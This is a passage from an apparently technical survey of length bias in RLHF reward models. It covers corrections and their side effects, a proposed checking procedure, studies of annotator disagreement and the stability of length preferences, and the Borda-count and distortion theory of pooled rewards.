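The experiment supports this account of confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy. Confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15. Some shorter answers may have left out steps or alternatives that would have led to the right answer, in which case the shortening itself lowered accuracy. A run that shortened answers while holding confidence fixed could separate these explanations. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B has only a weak preference for long answers within prompts, and Lamparth and colleagues chose λ in advance instead of estimating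 it from the reward model, so they may have penalised length more than the reward model rewarded it. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one form of penalty, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other settings.

Shorter replies are also more likely to be sycophantic in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty on such questions would favour flattery, although the GRPO policies did not become measurably more sycophantic on the test used.

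### A correlation of zero with a larger bias

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the regression method on the same five reward models Fein and colleagues had studied. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four leading reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. On maths problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers, and the four leading models did so more strongly than before.

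The earlier invented example of the gift and mortgage questions shows how this can happen. A straight line fitted to all six answers rises by 0.014 per word, while within each prompt reward falls by 0.020 per word. Subtracting the line brings the pooled correlation to zero but strengthens the bias towards short answers within each prompt, where reward now falls by 0.034 per word.

The maths results fit the same explanation, but with the slope reversed. Harder problems probably lead to longer solutions with lower rewards, which makes the pooled line slope downwards. Subtracting that line then adds reward for length.

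When the corrected scores were used to choose among several answers to each prompt, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval improved for two reward models and fell for two others. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Two of these declines were larger than sampling noise could explain. The direction-removal method did better, improving results for four of the five reward models, but it also made them worse in one setting. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were partly testing their own method.

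A developer can avoid the problem with pooling by subtracting each prompt's average length and average reward before fitting the regression. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a version of this. The subtraction removes constant differences between prompts, but answers to the same prompt can still differ in features other than length.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

A fixed test set for reward models consists of answers written in advance, usually by models other than the policy that the developer will train. Accuracy on it depends on how the corrected reward model scores those answers, but the outcome of training also depends on which answers the policy tends to write and what else about them changes when they get shorter. The same correction would help a policy whose longest answers are padded and no more accurate than the rest, but harm one whose longest answers are the careful ones.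 The developer could not tell from the test set which of these results to expect.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple model. Describe each answer by three numbers, for length, confidence and correctness. Only correctness matters to the user, but the reward model adds up all three:

true reward = correctness, learned reward = length + confidence + correctness.

The correction removes length from the sum. Among the reference model's answers, each number follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. The optimal policy then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the averages by

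change in confidence = −corr(length, confidence)/β, change in correctness = −corr(length, correctness)/β.

The table applies this to four reference models, with β = 1 and correlations chosen for illustration. A negative correlation with confidence means the model's longer answers contain more hedging.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
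|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution of one bias for another |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows. Accuracy, correlation with length and every other statistic from the test set are therefore the same, even if someone supplies the true reward of each test answer. Adding more features or statistics of the same answers to the benchmark doesn't help tell the rows apart.

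The theorem applies to single exchanges and to a policy that exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty, whereas the GRPO experiment stopped after 600 steps. It also requires that rewards and features stay within bounds on the reference model's answers, that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The last condition is only roughly true of real text, since a very short answer can't contain many exclamation marks. The theorem proves that four such reference models exist, but not how common each outcome is. It also doesn't rule out using a test set sampled from the developer's own reference model, which in this example would reveal the two correlations. In practice, such a sample may contain too few of the unusual answers that a strongly trained policy will write.

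A second theorem shows that a developer can determine the outcome from measurements on the policies themselves. These measurements are the average true reward and the average of every irrelevant feature, both for a policy trained on the original reward and for one trained on the corrected reward. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by those averages. In practice, nobody observes the true reward or has a complete list of irrelevant features, so passing the test shows only that no measured feature changed. The definition is also strict, because it counts any change in another irrelevant feature as a side effect, even a welcome drop in flattery.

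Rankings also don't reflect the spread of the rewards. A correction usually changes this spread, which affects training in the same way as a change in β. Two reward models can therefore agree on every pair in a benchmark and still produce different policies.

Benchmark accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly in Shinoda and colleagues' experiments. A reward model with 70 billion parameters had the highest overall score on both benchmarks, but policies trained on its labels often did worse than those trained on labels from the much smaller corrected models.

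### The record of published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none included the measurements needed to certify success. In five, the quality of the policy's answers fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new re-test. Another 12 evaluated trained or selected answers and reported an improvement, but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 did not measure changes in the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured a policy's stated confidence.

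Lack of certification isn't evidence of failure. The 12 works with improvements met most researchers' expectations at the time, and their gains may well be real. Some researchers also looked for problems in their own results. Singhal and colleagues published the settings in which their corrections made policies worse. Huang and colleagues stated the assumption about long answers that their method relies on, and checked their policies on eight benchmarks unrelated to length. The count of five includes any work with at least one bad setting, even if the work mostly improved its policies.

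### A checking procedure

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on answers selected using the corrected reward or produced by a model trained with it. A developer could do this in the following steps.

1. Choose at least two reference models from different families, one of them the model that will actually go through training. A correction that works with only one of them may depend on how length goes with other features in that model's answers.

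2. For each reference model, produce one set of answers with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, using the same prompts. Best-of-N is the cheapest way. It uses only the order of the scores, so a developer who plans to train a policy should also do short training runs, and report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction.

3. Measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in both sets. Confidence needs two numbers, the average that the policy states and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. For sycophancy, count how often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Correctness should include questions with free-text answers, since the multiple-choice test missed the damage in the GRPO experiment. The within-prompt correlation of length and corrected reward belongs here too.

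4. Decide in advance how large a change has to be to count. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points between two policies. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.56 to 0.41 but not a loss of 2 points. Training runs also differ from one another, so each setting needs several.

5. If correctness falls while the other features hold steady, try subtracting only part of the correction. An improvement at half strength means that the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes the answers worse, length was probably carrying information that users needed.

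6. If confidence or sycophancy rises, repeat all the measurements after any further correction. A second penalty, aimed at confidence, can shift the policy towards yet another feature in the same way as the first.

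## When and why annotators disagree

For a given prompt, all the corrections described so far change the reward for length by the same amount for every user. That works if people's disagreements about length are random. But if some people consistently want short answers and others want long ones, any such correction favours one group over the other.

A three-to-one vote on the necklace answers could have several explanations. The dissenter may have clicked the wrong button. The prompt may be unclear, so that three people judged the answers as advice on choosing a gift and the fourth judged them as a quick recommendation. The dissenter may like short answers in general. Or some of the four may have had no real preference and picked an answer because the task required one.

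Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors from legitimate variation. Errors include careless clicks, misread instructions and interface faults, and better training and clearer guidelines can reduce them. Legitimate variation comes from ambiguous tasks and people's different views, and training won't make annotators with different views prefer the same answer.

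### Telling the causes apart

A dataset with one label per pair can't show disagreement. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets have either a single annotator per pair or a single combined label. Several votes per pair can show a split but not its cause. Noise alone can produce a lot of disagreement, and the amount depends on how many people vote. Suppose all annotators favour the same answer, but each independently picks it only 80% of the time. Three annotators would then split on 48% of such pairs, four on 59% and five on 67%.

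Finding the cause takes more information:

| What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Who cast each vote | Whether the person who chose the short answer also does so on other pairs |
| Strength of preference, with an option for a tie | Whether the voters are far apart or nearly indifferent |
| The same person's vote on the same pair some days later | Whether the person still holds the preference |
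| Votes with the two answers in either order | Whether the position on the screen influenced the choice |
| Votes after adding the missing detail to the prompt | Whether an unclear prompt caused the split |
| A short written reason | Whether the voters were judging the same thing |

Asking people to judge the same pair twice shows how often they agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how language models should use what they remember about a user, had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, that is the rate to expect if each vote matches the person's usual choice 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that rate, two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT labelers is therefore hard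 to interpret without knowing how consistent each labeler was.

People were also less consistent when their first preference was slight. They chose the same side again in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called one answer only slightly better, and in 74% of the other 46. The numbers are small, but the researchers considered slight preferences unreliable enough to leave them out when testing models.

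Standard data processing often discards this information. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five votes per pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If five people vote −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, this procedure keeps the first three votes and records that the first answer is better. It discards the votes of the two people who clearly preferred the second answer.

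The filtered votes have a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The similarly filtered HelpSteer2-Preference has a κ of 0.88. Zhang and colleagues kept the high-disagreement pairs in the original HelpSteer2 ratings and found a κ of 0.39. Filtering may not explain the whole difference, because the original annotators rated each answer separately instead of comparing the two. But a high κ in a published dataset may result as much from removing dissenting votes as from annotators sharing a preference.

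### How often preferences diverge, and over what

Zhang and colleagues studied HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, the source of the necklace example. They call a pair of answers diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
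| Annotators in total | 189 | About 1,000 |
| Weighted κ | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because MultiPref's annotators compared the answers directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs but more pairs with significant preferences on both sides, so which dataset shows more disagreement depends on how disagreement is defined.

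Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. The table shows how often each cause occurred among the pairs they examined.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
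| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity, or how much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
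| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. If these percentages hold for all diverging pairs, length contributes to disagreement on roughly 15% of MultiPref pairs and 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Each column adds up to just over 160%, so the average case had about 1.6 causes, and making the two answers equally long wouldn't settle every dispute that involves verbosity. For example, the long necklace answer is also a numbered list, so a voter may have disliked its format as well.

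Annotators can also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. One HelpSteer2 user only asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which is a database program. One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Annotators who disagree here may have the same taste but different ideas of what the user wanted, and a more specific prompt could resolve the disagreement. Ambiguity is hard to separate from a taste for brevity, though, because adding "in two sentences" to the necklace question would probably also make annotators agree more.

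The errors category covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may miss or consider unimportant. It doesn't cover wrong clicks by annotators, so the 14% and 24% don't measure how many votes were slips. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, but the taxonomy wasn't set up to measure annotation error, which would require repeated votes.

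Three of the researchers independently coded another 50 diverging pairs from each dataset to check whether they would assign the same causes. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, κ was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's α, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement, so a different team might have produced somewhat different percentages. The percentages are also imprecise because the samples are small. A figure of 38% has a margin of error of about ten points either way with 100 cases, and about 13 with 50.

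Another reason for caution about verbosity's lead is that the coders were explaining other people's choices, and a difference in length is easier to see than most other differences. They may sometimes have attributed a vote to length when the annotator had a different reason. The mix of prompts also affects the results, as the refusal rows show, because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers.

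### Whether a taste for length lasts

The taxonomy classifies votes, so it doesn't show whether people have lasting preferences. If everyone wanted long answers on some days and short ones on others, votes would still split over length, but nobody would have a lasting preference that a model could learn. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for lasting preferences in PRISM, one of the datasets in Verhoeven and colleagues' memorization study. In each PRISM conversation, up to four language models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers in 7,978 conversations with 1,396 people. Half of the participants had six or seven conversations, and nobody had more.

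They first estimated how ratings depended on length across all participants:

rating = α_c + Σ β_k x_k + μ_m + π_p + error.

The constant α_c accounts for whatever the answers in conversation c share, such as the prompt and how generously the participant rates. As with a within-prompt correlation, only differences between answers to the same message affect the other estimates. The x_k are 12 features of the answer, including the logarithm of its word count, its lists and headings, and its refusal language. The terms μ_m and π_p account for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

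Length had the largest weight of all the features. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation received 5.56 more points, with a standard error of 0.31. The weight was higher for long prompts and for conversations about controversial topics. (These are associations, so the weight may include credit for useful information that longer answers contained.)

Chen and colleagues then let the length weight vary between people and between conversations:

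length weight = β + u_i + v_c,

where u_i belongs to person i and stays the same in all that person's conversations, while v_c changes from one conversation to the next. They divided each person's ratings by their spread so that people who use the whole scale don't appear to have stronger tastes. The average weight was then 0.23. The standard deviation was 0.17 between people and also 0.17 between conversations.

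If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 9% of people have a negative length weight, meaning they tend to rate shorter answers higher, even though the average person rewards length. The weight also varies between conversations, because someone who usually likes detail will sometimes want a brief reply. With this variation included, the weight is negative in 17% of conversations.

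Under this model, people's lasting taste for length differed too much for chance to explain. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 datasets in which everyone had the same lasting taste for length, and the test statistic never exceeded 5.7, compared with 103 in the actual data. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for some people habitually writing longer prompts.

Measuring one person's taste is much harder. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the length weight in each, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. Their simulations gave about 0.04 even when people differed by the estimated amount, because three conversations contain too little information. The low correlation therefore neither supports nor rules out a stable taste. Another estimate, which relied on fewer assumptions, was so imprecise that it was compatible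 with no lasting differences. The case for a stable taste therefore depends heavily on the first model.

### Requests for shorter answers

The participants' comments provide separate evidence. Participants wrote open feedback after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. The rules found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. For each rated conversation, the researchers calculated the share of the person's other conversations with requests for shorter answers, minus the share with requests for longer ones.

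People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. We can score these requests from 0, for no net requests for brevity, to 1, for requests in all their other conversations. An increase of one standard deviation in this score lowered the length weight by 0.78 points, a modest change compared with the average weight of 5.56. Going from 0 to 1 lowered it by 6.16 points (standard error 1.54), enough to cancel the average weight entirely, although very few people were so consistent. When the score included only earlier conversations, the drop was 3.50 points, so people's past requests carried some information about their later ratings.

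Requests about length had no detectable relation to the length weight of the conversation they appeared in. If such requests simply revealed what people want, the two should be related. One possible reason none was detected is that someone may give a long answer the top rating for its content and then complain that it was too long.

An independent coder's check suggested that the rules also missed about four-fifths of the requests, and that around a quarter of what they flagged wasn't a request. Chen and colleagues added this analysis after writing their research plan and describe it as exploratory. They can't say whether better coding would make the relationship stronger or weaker.

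Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Their relative priorities added no detectable information about the length weight once the model included the requests. Asking users on a settings page whether they value "helpful" answers may therefore reveal little about how long they want those answers to be.

Even the requests barely helped predict individual choices. A model with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of new pairs correctly, and adding the requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model that also used no personal information gained 1.11 points. With only six conversations to learn from, a real difference between people can still be of little use for prediction.

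PRISM also covers a narrow range of lengths. Its answers date from late 2023, and the researchers who built it capped the length of the output. The median answer has 57 words, close to the length of the short necklace answer. Someone who preferred 80 words to 40 in PRISM might still find 356 words excessive.

Some evidence suggests that people's general wishes for AI behaviour last longer than one session. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of the original participants their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave and let them revise the text. The average edit was 57 characters. But it is easy to approve existing text, and the descriptions concern behaviour in general, so they are weak evidence about preferences for response length.

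### Votes without a settled preference

Some splits may not reflect preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check whether votes express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or gave different answers when the wording changed. They distinguish four kinds of response:

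- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. The remedy is to exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions.
- A genuine preference persists over time and across equivalent wordings. Only here do Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods that represent several tastes.

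They also looked for inconsistency in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which the same person rated nearly identical prompts and answers, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

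These cases show that some ratings are unstable, but not that unstable ratings are typical. The 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, so the share of non-attitudes among them can't be used to estimate the share in the whole dataset. A score can also change without a change in preference. PRISM participants saw several answers at once, so a person whose taste hadn't changed could score the same greeting 50 next to a better reply and 100 next to a worse one. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing ratings only within a conversation.

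Not every genuine preference deserves a separate answer. In a forced choice, people may split over two answers that they would all accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether answers to locally relevant questions were acceptable, without choosing between them. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three people.

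This is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it appears, because the participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that many at random would produce about the same figure, 80%. Still, it shows how readily people accept more than one answer when the task lets them. Following the majority does little harm if the annotator who chose the short necklace answer would have been content with the long one, but more if the long answer would have annoyed them. A forced choice doesn't distinguish these cases, though a scale for strength of preference helps.

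Removing inconsistent annotators may also remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by about 13 points out of 100. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers had no independent measure of harm, so they could not show which verdicts were right, and they leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

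Consistency is also a limited test. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will vote the same way each time a comparison is repeated, and so will one who always takes it to mean "quick to read". The two may disagree about what the question means rather than about which answer better fits a shared meaning. Finding out would require written reasons or clearer instructions.

### One length weight for different people

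Some of the disagreement about length is probably noise or a passing mood, but the link between people's earlier requests and their later ratings is hard to explain unless some of them have lasting preferences about length. So an average preference for longer answers can coexist with a minority who prefer shorter ones.

Taken at face value, Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that a reward model that learns the average length weight of 0.23 applies it to everyone, including the 9% whose own weight is below zero. Correcting the model by setting the weight to zero would suit those people better, but it would ignore a preference that most of the others showed in their ratings. The people with weights above 0.46, also about 9%, would lose the most.

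If a reward model rewards length more than its annotators did on average, reducing its weight on length to their average corrects an error. Reducing it further favours people who like short answers over people who like long ones. A test that counts only zero correlation between reward and length as success builds that choice into the measurement.

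## What one pooled reward does with disagreeing annotators

Suppose that 60% of users like detail and 40% like brevity, and that the second group feels more strongly about it. For a user in the first group, the long answer is worth 2 more than the short one. For a user in the second, it is worth 4 less. The average advantage of the long answer is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4,

so users are better off on average with the short answer.

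Now let all these users compare the two answers, each following a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. The first group picks the long answer σ(2) = 88% of the time, and the second picks it σ(−4) = 2% of the time. Overall, the long answer wins

0.6·σ(2) + 0.4·σ(−4) = 53.6%

of the comparisons. A pooled reward, meaning one reward function fitted to everyone's votes together, therefore puts the long answer ahead by log(0.536/0.464) = 0.14. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the long one about 81% of the time. A policy trained on the average utility would write it 2% of the time.

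The pooled reward matches the votes exactly, so collecting more votes wouldn't change it. But a vote carries little information about how much the voter cares. The second group already picks the short answer 98% of the time. If their dislike of the long answer were ten times as strong, that figure could rise only to 100%. The long answer would still win 52.8% of comparisons, even though its average advantage would fall from −0.4 to −14.8.

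(The example assumes that one person's 4 is comparable with another person's 2. In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of a preference shows only in how consistently someone votes, and people can be consistent about things that hardly matter to them.)

### The pooled reward as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled reward represents when there are more than two answers. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, passing moods, and random slips. Their main theorem is that the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according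 to their place on each ballot.

The theorem holds when the set of possible answers is finite, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and every pair of answers comes up equally often. The reward model must also be able to give any answer any score, without limits from a neural network's architecture. A small penalty on large scores guarantees a single best fit. Without it, an answer that won every comparison would need an infinite score.

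The proof is short. Write p(a, c) for the share of annotators' votes that a wins against c. Leaving out the penalty, the best-fitting rewards satisfy, for every answer a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other answers c. The left side is the total of a's predicted win rates, and the right side is the total of its actual win rates. Suppose r(a) is no higher than r(b). Then a's predicted win rate against any third answer is no higher than b's, and a's predicted win rate against b is at most one half. The left side for a is therefore no larger than the left side for b. The same must hold for the right sides, so a's Borda count is no higher than b's. It follows that an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Repeating the argument with r(a) strictly lower than r(b) gives the converse, and the penalty only adds a term that also rises with the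 reward.

An answer's Borda count is also its average percentile, meaning the share of all answers that an annotator ranks below it (counting ties as half), averaged over annotators. However much an annotator hates an answer, they can't rank it lower than last.

With two answers, the one that wins more than half of the votes has the higher Borda count. With three, the pooled reward can disagree with both the majority and the average, as in this example from Siththaranjan and colleagues:

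| Answer | Value to users | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The 10% of annotators who value B at 1 all value A at 0. A beats each of the other answers with 60% of the votes and has by far the highest average utility, but B still comes first because it beats C with 90% of the votes.

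Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that DPO also follows the Borda count, and gave an example in which three equally large groups value summaries by length. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the highest Borda count, even though its average value is 1 and the other two average 1.33.

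The medium summary leads narrowly, winning 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, a policy trained on the pooled reward would write it 36% of the time, compared with 2% for a policy trained on the average utility. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity. Someone who cared about equal treatment might still defend the medium summary, because it has a utility of 1 for everyone, while each of the others has a utility of 0 for two of the three groups.

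### Dependence on which answers the dataset compares

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers are in the data. If a dataset contains many very long answers, an answer gains especially by beating those. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and a second group of equal size values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has a higher average value than the first, 5 against 4.5. The pooled reward ranks the second answer above the first when the third makes up 2% of the answers in the data, but below it when the third makes up 4%. Even unlimited data wouldn't remove this effect.

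To see how often such reversals could happen, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups valued each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. Varying the frequency could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. In half of the affected cases, a moderate departure from equal sampling was enough. The percentages are only suggestive because the options came from surveys, not from a language model.

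Under the Borda count, annotators can also sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who wants short answers and sees medium ones as the main competition could vote against medium answers every time, even when the alternative is a long answer they like less.

### When the pooled reward agrees with the average

Each person's utility for an answer can be written as the average utility plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if these deviations are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, the pooled reward ranks answers by average utility, except for some unusual distributions. Ordinary noise in people's judgments may come close to meeting these conditions.

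Tastes for length don't meet the theorem's condition. Someone who finds 350 words too many will usually object to 400 as well, so that person's deviations are correlated. People probably also disagree more about very long answers than about answers of ordinary length. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for disagreements about length, though the pooled ranking may still be right, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

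### How much utility pooling can lose

The examples show that a pooled reward can choose the wrong answer, but not how costly the mistake can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost with a quantity from the theory of voting called distortion. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and the user prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The number k sets how reliably votes follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is the largest possible value, over all populations of users, of

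best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy,

with unlimited comparisons. When the policy has to stay within a certain KL distance of the reference model, the best achievable utility is that of the best policy within the same distance. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users could end up with a third of what was possible.

The 60/40 example fits this framework with k = 4. The majority values the long answer at 0.5 and the short one at 0, while the minority values them at 0 and 1. Always writing the long answer gives an average utility of 0.3, and always writing the short one gives 0.4, for a ratio of 1.33. Much worse populations exist. The bounds depend on the quantity

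D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)).

| Setting | Distortion of RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|
| No limit on KL distance | More than D, and at most D²; at least about k when k is large |
| Limited KL distance, the two answers in each pair drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Limited KL distance, answers paired in a correlated way | No upper limit for any k |

If a user picks the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, k is 4.6, D is 2.34, and D² is 5.5.

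D measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. Near zero, the curve rises steeply, so a slight preference moves the vote share a lot for its size. Strong preferences move it less per unit of utility, because the curve flattens, and D is the ratio between the two rates. Some of this loss is unavoidable if each user contributes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gets great value from one answer and everyone else slightly prefers the rest, with the groups sized so that every comparison splits evenly. That one answer has D times the average utility of the others, but the votes are coin flips, and no method could find it from them. (With Nash learning, another way of training on comparisons, the distortion is never worse than D.)

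The exponential case arises when the comparisons mostly involve an answer that the policy can hardly ever write. Suppose nearly all comparisons are against answer C, which most users love but the reference model almost never produces. The KL limit keeps the policy from producing C often, so the real choice is between A and B. Most users get a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B and gets nothing from A or C. The rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Most users nearly always pick C over either, so the minority's choices are enough to give B the higher reward. With k = 4.6 and a minority of 4%, training moves the policy to B, although A has about five times the average utility. With k = 10 and a suitably smaller minority, A's average utility can be more than 600 times B's.

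Such a mismatch between the dataset and the reference model is plausible, because developers often train on public comparisons of answers that other models wrote. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can still occur when the compared answers come from the reference model.

The loss has no limit when the choice of one answer in a pair affects which answer it is compared with, because rewards then depend on each answer's particular opponents. In an invented chain of answers, each answer is a little longer than the one before. At every step, a small new group goes from no benefit to full benefit, and everyone who was already benefiting loses a tenth of the maximum utility. With k = 4.6, the average utility can grow by 15% at each step even though the shorter answer wins slightly more than half of the votes. If the dataset almost always compares neighbours, the pooled reward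 falls along the whole chain. After 20 steps, the last answer has 16 times the average utility of the first but the lowest reward, and a longer chain increases this ratio without limit. Comparing the first answer with the last would expose the problem, but the dataset contains hardly any such pairs.

Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the same kind of fit, shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairings are not independent either.

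These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how common they are. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, as if annotators had compared many answers to it. In practice, most prompts have only a few answers, and the reward model has to generalise from other prompts.

### Decisive scores for divided votes

Pooling would do less harm if the reward model gave similar scores to answers that divide people, because training would then give the policy little push toward either one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets behind their taxonomy of disagreement. They used the size of the reward gap to predict which pairs were diverging, meaning that annotators had significant preferences on both sides, and treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging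 pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.49 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.40 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority votes | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every vote | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Rating prediction, trained on combined ratings | – | 0.49 |
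| Rating prediction, trained on every rating | – | 0.48 |

None of the reward models did better than chance. Each test set had only 500 pairs, and perhaps 55 of the MultiPref pairs had significant preferences on both sides, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Nemotron's 0.40 may reflect a real tendency to give diverging pairs larger score gaps. That would make sense if people disagree strongly mainly about very different answers, which also tend to get very different scores.

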